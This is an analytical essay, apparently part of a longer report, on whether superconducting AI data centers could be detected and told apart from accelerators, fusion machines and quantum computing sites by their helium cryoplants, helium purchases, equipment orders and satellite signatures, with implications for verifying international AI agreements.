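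Over the longer term, scarcity may make cryoplants harder to identify. After earlier shortages, many universities bought equipment to recover and reliquefy their helium. The head of physics and astronomy at the University of California, Los Angeles told Physics Today that his department was buying a small fraction of the helium it would have bought five or ten years ago. If more institutions do this, more sites will have compressors, gas storage and a liquefier, and fewer will need regular deliveries. Both changes would make these sites look more like a small superconducting computer.

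How much the shortage would reveal depends mostly on when the owner filled the plant. An owner who had filled a cryoplant in 2025, when helium was plentiful, would have needed only top-ups during the shortage. A few spare tanks of gas could cover those for years, because helium gas in a sealed tank does not boil away as the liquid in a shipping container does. The shortage would mainly expose an owner who had to fill a large new plant during it, and mainly to the supplier.

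### Helium-3

Helium-3 is so rare that even a small purchase can be informative. Its nucleus has two protons and one neutron, while almost all helium is helium-4, which has two of each. Goodin estimates that the world produced 40,000 liters of helium-3 gas in 2025, or about 5 kilograms. Most of it comes from Canada, Russia and the United States. The only US source, in South Carolina, collects it from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

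Quantum computers with superconducting qubits need helium-3 because ordinary helium (helium-4) cannot cool them far enough. Pumping vapor away from liquid helium cools the liquid, but below about 1 K there is too little vapor to pump. A dilution refrigerator avoids this limit with a mixture of the two isotopes. Below about 0.87 K the mixture separates into two layers, one rich in helium-3 and the other mostly helium-4 with a little helium-3 dissolved in it. A pump removes helium-3 from the second layer, and more helium-3 atoms cross from the first to replace it. Crossing the boundary absorbs heat, much as evaporation does. The second layer can hold about 6 percent helium-3 even near absolute zero, so the process still works at 0.01 K.

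Digital logic at 4 K needs only ordinary helium, so a large purchase of helium-3 is more likely to be for quantum computing or neutron detectors, another major use, than for a superconducting AI computer.

A helium-3 purchase for a large quantum computer would also be much easier to notice. Dilution refrigerators commonly hold tens of liters of helium-3 gas. If each held 50 liters, a quantum computer with 100 of them would need 5,000 liters, an eighth of the world's annual production. The few organizations that sell helium-3 could hardly overlook an order that large. By comparison, the first fill for a one-plant AI site is about one ten-thousandth of the annual production of ordinary helium.

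A small helium-3 order is harder to interpret. Researchers have tested superconducting digital circuits at temperatures down to 0.01 K, so a company developing AI chips might own a dilution refrigerator for experiments. A site could also contain both quantum and AI computers. An owner might even buy some helium-3 to make an AI site look like a quantum laboratory, though the purchase would attract attention because the helium-3 market is very small and closely watched.

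The absence of helium-3 orders is weaker evidence. If the records were complete, an analyst could rule out a large machine with superconducting qubits, but not an accelerator or a photonic quantum computer like PsiQuantum's.

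## Comparing the cases: could an observer tell a superconducting AI site from others?

A superconducting AI site would use less power and release less heat than GPUs doing the same work, but a large one would probably need a helium plant. The table shows how each signature would change if Snowcap's claimed 25-fold gain in energy efficiency were real. The comparison is for an owner who replaces 100 MW of GPUs with a 4 MW superconducting site and buys one cryoplant instead of thousands of cryocoolers.

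| Signature | Compared with a GPU site of equal performance | What it helps with | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Shrinks from 100 MW to about 4 MW | Detection | Utilities; anyone with satellite images, if the substation is outdoors |
| Waste heat | Shrinks by the same factor | Detection, and checking whether the site is running | Operators of thermal satellites, aircraft and drones |
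| Helium gas tanks | New | Detection, and identifying a possible cryoplant | Anyone with sharp satellite images |
| Cold box | New | Identifying a cryoplant | The manufacturer, visitors, and people who see it arrive |
| Sound | Fewer fans and generators, but new compressors | Very little | People near the fence |
| Helium deliveries | New, but small after the first fill | Identification, for someone who knows the buyer | Gas suppliers; sometimes customs officials |
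| Plant orders | New | Early detection, and identifying the buyer | The manufacturer and possibly its government |
| Permits | Fewer generators to license; gas tanks and compressors may need permits of their own | Detection and identification | Local authorities; the public, where authorities publish them |

The signatures that would shrink in a switch to superconducting computers are visible to anyone who buys satellite images. Apart from the gas tanks, the new signatures are mostly visible to people who deal with the site, such as manufacturers, gas companies and permit offices. A research group like Epoch AI would therefore lose more information from the switch than an intelligence agency, or a treaty inspectorate that could demand supplier records.

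Even a cold box would show only that the site cools something to about 4.5 K. To identify a superconducting AI computer, an observer would have to rule out everything else that people cool with helium.

### What else has a helium plant

There seems to be no public count of the cryoplants operating today. The nearest figure comes from Linde Engineering's *Linde Kryotechnik*, which reports that the Swiss company has supplied more than 1,000 plants, twice the total Linde has given elsewhere. The 1,000 figure includes hydrogen plants, small university machines and probably many retired plants, and it excludes plants from all other manufacturers.

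Many helium refrigerators are small. Cold Facts' *Exploring Fullcryo's Helium Refrigeration and Liquefaction Platform* (2026), an article by the supplier Fullcryo USA, lists standard machines with 160 to 1,400 watts of cooling at 4.5 K and shows a larger 4 kW machine. At CERN's efficiency and Snowcap's claimed gain, 4 kW of cooling would be enough for superconducting computers that replace 25 MW of GPUs. Fullcryo offers the same product line to accelerator laboratories, fusion projects, quantum computing centers and helium producers, so an observer could infer little about a machine's use from an order for it.

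Fermilab's *Cryogenic facilities* describes twelve helium refrigerators and liquefiers at five of the laboratory's facilities. Some of their capacities are given in liters of liquid helium per hour and have to be converted to watts to get a total. Judging by Fullcryo's product range, a machine that produces 400 liters an hour is about as large as one with 1,400 watts of cooling. On that basis, the twelve provide roughly 8.5 kW, about half as much as one LHC plant. One building is used to test accelerator components and also supports quantum computing research, so an outsider who knew which refrigerator was running there still could not tell what it was cooling.

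ITER has a much larger plant, with 75 kW of cooling at 4.5 K. At CERN's efficiency it would use about 19 MW, and if Snowcap's claim is right, it could cool a superconducting computer that replaces about 470 MW of GPUs. Assystem, an engineering company that worked on the project, describes a building 120 meters long, 45 meters wide and 20 meters high, with 2,600 square meters of outdoor storage. ITER has 18 helium compressors and keeps two nitrogen cold boxes outside. The plans in *Europe to equip the biggest cryoplant in the world* (2014) included two tanks, each 37 meters long and 4.4 meters wide, for helium that escapes when a magnet suddenly warms up. A very large superconducting computer could have all of these features too. An observer could recognize ITER by the reactor building next to the plant. According to Fusion for Energy's *The Cryoplant Buildings stand ready to cool ITER*, a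 130-meter bridge carries the cold helium to that building.

Some plants that look similar do not cool to 4.5 K. Air Liquide makes 20 K refrigerators for neutron sources and for vacuum chambers used to test spacecraft. Fullcryo's 20 K refrigerators range from 200 watts to 10 kW and have an oil removal unit, a cold box and a helium tank, as 4.5 K plants do. Air-separation plants, which distill air into oxygen and nitrogen, also have cold boxes and are far more common than helium plants.

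The table lists features that would help an observer tell these sites from a computing site. The number of US helium producers is Goodin's count for 2023.

| Type of site | Known examples or sizes | What separates it from a computing site |
|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerator | LHC: eight plants of 18 kW at 4.5 K | A ring or a long, straight tunnel |
| Fusion machine | ITER: 75 kW at 4.5 K | A reactor building and a very large power supply for the magnets |
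| Helium producer | 22 private plants in the United States | A natural gas pipeline, and full helium containers leaving the site |
| University helium liquefier | Often 40 to 400 liters an hour | Laboratories nearby that use the liquid |
| Air-separation plant | No count found | Tall distillation columns, oxygen and nitrogen tanks, and no need for helium |
| Rocket or spacecraft test site | 0.2 to 10 kW at 20 K | Test stands, hydrogen tanks or a large vacuum chamber |
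| Magnet test site | Fermilab's Industrial Building 1: about 650 liters an hour | Magnets arriving and leaving, and cooling that varies with the tests |
| Quantum computing site | PsiQuantum in Brisbane: 36 kW at 4.5 K | Possibly nothing visible from outside |

Quantum computing sites are the hardest to rule out, because photonic machines like PsiQuantum's need a similar cryoplant and no helium-3. But an AI site that served many users would probably need much more network capacity than a quantum computer, and a telecommunications company would know how much it had installed.

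### Two AI sites among 100,000

Because look-alikes are so much more common than superconducting AI sites, even a good search would mostly find the wrong thing. Suppose a region has 100,000 industrial sites, of which 200 have cryoplants and 2 of those cool AI computers. An image-recognition program picks out 80 percent of the cryoplants, whatever they cool, and mistakenly picks out 0.1 percent of the other sites. These numbers are only illustrative. The program would produce:

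200 × 80% = 160 cryoplants

99,800 × 0.1% ≈ 100 other sites

The list has about 260 candidates. On average it includes 2 × 80% = 1.6 of the AI sites, so the chance that any given candidate is one of them is:

1.6 / 260 ≈ 0.6%

Better image recognition would barely help, because the program cannot detect what a cryoplant is cooling. Even if it never misidentified anything else as a cryoplant, the chance would rise only to 1.6 / 160, or 1 percent.

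If the region had 1,000 cryoplants, the number Linde has supplied, the list would grow to about 900 sites, and the chance that any one of them is a superconducting AI site would fall to 0.2 percent. This substitution is crude because Linde's total covers the whole world and many decades. The figure of two AI sites is an assumption, since none have been publicly reported. If none exist, every candidate is a false alarm.

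In *OGNet*, for example, Sheng, Irvin and colleagues (2020) trained a program to find oil refineries, using aerial images of 127 refineries and about 5,500 other places, some chosen because they looked similar. In a test on 706 new images, it found all nine refineries and wrongly flagged three other images. The team then ran it on the continental United States, divided into 5.1 million images. After they dropped two regions with many errors, 1,902 candidates remained. People checked them all and found 114 refineries (6 percent of the list) and 336 petroleum terminals. Typical mistakes were grain elevators, water-treatment plants and chemical plants.

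In the test, three-quarters of the program's candidates were refineries. In the national search, the share fell to 6 percent, largely because refineries made up about 1.3 percent of the test images but only about 0.003 percent of the national ones. The search was still useful, since checking 1,902 places takes far less work than checking 5.1 million.

The program found 73.5 percent of the refineries in public databases, and close to half of the apparent misses were due to wrong locations in those databases. The example's 80 percent detection rate is therefore plausible for large, distinctive facilities, but its error rate of 0.1 percent looks too optimistic. Even if the petroleum terminals count as successes, Sheng and colleagues had 1,452 false alarms, compared with 100 in the example. If a search for cryoplants had that many false alarms and found 73.5 percent of the plants, the chance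 that a candidate was an AI site would be about 0.1 percent.

Cryoplants could also be harder to recognize than refineries, which have many large round tanks. At the 2.5-meter pixel size of the images the refinery program used, one of CERN's new helium tanks would be about 11 pixels long and less than two wide.

### What a plant order adds

An order for a helium plant seems like strong additional evidence, because only 200 of the 100,000 sites would have placed one. It is easy to overestimate how strong. An AI site is about 310 times as likely as an average other site to appear on the image-based list, and about 505 times as likely to have ordered a helium plant. Someone who treated these signs as independent would multiply both ratios by the initial odds:

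(2 / 99,998) × 310 × 505 ≈ 3.1

The chance that the site is an AI site is 1 percent, not the 76 percent implied by odds of 3.1 to 1. The tanks and the order both result from the same cryoplant, so the order rules out the 100 sites without a cryoplant but none of the 160 sites with one.

The buyer's identity would add new information. Suppose order records were complete and the analyst could find a convincing explanation, such as a tunnel, a reactor or a published research program, for 95 percent of the cryoplants that do not serve AI. The table shows how the list would shrink.

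| Evidence | Candidates left | AI sites expected among them | Chance per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 2 | 0.002% |
| Satellite images | 260 | 1.6 | 0.6% |
| Images and a plant order | 160 | 1.6 | 1% |
| Images, an order and no convincing explanation | 9.5 | 1.6 | 17% |

Ten sites are few enough to investigate individually. With complete order records, the analyst could skip the image search and check the buyer behind each of the 200 orders. About 12 unexplained sites would remain, each with the same 17 percent chance of being an AI site. That list would include both AI sites, whereas the program misses a fifth of such sites. Images would then be more useful for checking what a buyer had built than for finding sites.

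Real records would have gaps. Orders from a domestic manufacturer in another country might be missing, and a plant's first owner might have sold it. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 95 percent of the other cryoplants have convincing explanations. If the figure were 80 percent, more than 30 candidates would remain after the image search, with a chance of about 5 percent each.

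Analysts can use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, built a simplified one to estimate whether a country would try to acquire nuclear weapons. They found the first results promising but had compared only two countries. A similar network for superconducting AI would have no confirmed cases to learn from.

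### How nuclear inspectors combine weak signs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on this kind of problem for decades. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) describes a reference work in which the agency lists equipment, materials and techniques for each step of making nuclear fuel. The agency rates each item as a strong, medium or weak indicator, depending on how specific it is to that step. Reed and Feldman note that investigations often begin with scattered, incomplete signs, and that staff need a way to decide which to pursue.

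Reed and Feldman suggest two additional ratings. One would show how necessary an item is. The rotors of uranium centrifuges, for example, can be made from either a special steel or carbon fiber, so neither material is essential. The other would show whether an item is always worth investigating. Uranium hexafluoride gas has several uses in the nuclear industry, so it does not identify a particular process, but an inspector would always want to know why it was there.

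A large cryoplant would score differently on each of these ratings. It is a weak indicator of AI because it has many other uses. It is close to essential for a superconducting computer that gives off several kilowatts at 4 K, since small cryocoolers would cancel most of the energy saving. A cryoplant whose owner had no obvious need for one would always be worth investigating. Helium is just as essential, but it is much too common to investigate every time.

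They would also sort indicators by project stage. A machine that winds carbon fiber into rotors belongs in a factory, so inspectors should not expect to find it in the finished enrichment plant. At a superconducting site, orders and the arrival of the cold box come before operation, while waste heat and yearly helium deliveries come after it starts. An analyst with images of only the finished site would have missed the best time to see the cold box. FAS similarly notes that images taken during construction of an ordinary data center can show the foundations and sometimes the planned rows of racks.

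Missing equipment can be informative too. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) proposed judging whether a nuclear program is peaceful by comparing what is present and what is absent with the government's stated purpose. Similarly, an observer of a cryoplant could check whether a supposed accelerator laboratory has an accelerator. Such a comparison would be less useful for a supposed quantum computing center, which might have everything the observer expected to see.

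Combining different kinds of evidence has worked at known sites. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment in which analysts used heat images, ordinary satellite images and public information to conclude that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. They already knew the reactor's location and purpose, which an analyst looking for a superconducting AI site would not know.

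Uranium enrichment also became harder to detect as it became more efficient. The first generation of plants used gaseous diffusion, which took a lot of space and power. Gas centrifuges need less space and about a tenth of the energy. In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, Kemp (2008) observed that centrifuge plants had no distinctive appearance or heat signature in overhead images. No publicly known method could detect one from more than a few kilometers away.

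Kemp proposed looking for the plants that supply the centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride. He estimated that a small plant would leak about 10 grams of the gas a day, and that the compound the gas forms in moist air might be detectable 200 to 300 kilometers away. But he took his leak rate from a single American plant of the 1960s, and the method needed a chemical test that did not yet exist. According to *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, by 2016 nobody had deployed a robust system for detecting nuclear programs through the environment.

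Air sampling would work even less well for a cryoplant, because ordinary air already contains about 5 parts per million of helium and a plant like one of CERN's would lose only a few kilograms a day. But Kemp's main idea, to look for what supports a facility when the facility itself is inconspicuous, applies well to superconducting computers. Their support would come from the manufacturers of large helium refrigerators.

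### More recognizable, or easier to miss?

A superconducting site may be more recognizable than a GPU site because so few places have its equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 4 MW superconducting site would be one of thousands of data centers of about its size or smaller, but one of far fewer sites with a multi-kilowatt helium plant. Perhaps only a few dozen sites have more than 10 kW of cooling at 4.5 K.

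Linde's early knowledge of PsiQuantum's Brisbane plant supports this argument, but it shows only that a manufacturer would know about a large plant, not that an independent researcher would.

The argument is also weaker for small machines, such as imec's shoebox-sized design, which would produce 1 kW of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten list two treaty proposals that would limit computers to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, respectively. Imec's design, at 2 × 10¹⁹, would exceed the lower limit. A treaty might therefore have to cover machines whose refrigerators would hardly stand out among those that laboratories order.

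The opposing argument is that superconducting sites would be easier to miss because they would be smaller and nobody has seen one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the power draw of 100,000 H100s as about 130 MW. With a 25-fold gain in energy efficiency, the same work would take about 5 MW. Satellites can reliably detect a 130 MW site but often cannot detect a 5 MW one, which would also fall far into the gap that Epoch AI acknowledges below 100 MW.

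Analysts would also lose a way to estimate how many chips they had missed. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the others are traceable too. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden GPU cluster. Superconducting chips would not appear in those totals. Proposals to track AI chips also rely on the few companies that dominate advanced chip packaging, fast memory and lithography machines. Snowcap expects to use existing factories and standard wafers, so its chips might not pass through all the same bottlenecks.

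The lack of precedents is a handicap, though probably a temporary one. Epoch AI uses known data centers to recognize new ones. Its *AI Data Centers* covered 75 in August 2026, and the map had 99 by the end of November. A few dozen examples can be enough to start an automated search. Marcum, Davis and colleagues used fewer than 100 examples to train a program to find Chinese missile sites, and it reached an average accuracy of 98.2 percent in tests. On 19.6 million images of southeastern China, it produced about 9,300 detections that still needed processing. Analysts could collect a few dozen images of cryoplants today, but they have no examples of superconducting AI sites.

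The small size is also uncertain. It depends on efficiency gains that nobody has yet demonstrated in a complete system, and on the owner using those gains to save power instead of doing more computing.

The difficulty of identifying a superconducting AI site with a large cryoplant depends mainly on who is looking. An outside researcher with satellite images would probably find such a site harder to detect than a GPU site of equal performance. A government with access to manufacturers' records could find it more easily, perhaps before construction began, but would still struggle to tell it from a quantum computing site. Both would have difficulty with a computer that needs a kilowatt of cooling or less.

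A treaty could narrow the difference by requiring manufacturers to report large refrigerators and owners to explain them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adapting the IAEA's design information verification, in which inspectors check a facility against its declared plans, to make sure that data centers have no undeclared computing rooms. At a site with a cryoplant, inspectors could also follow the helium lines from the cold box to see what each one cools.
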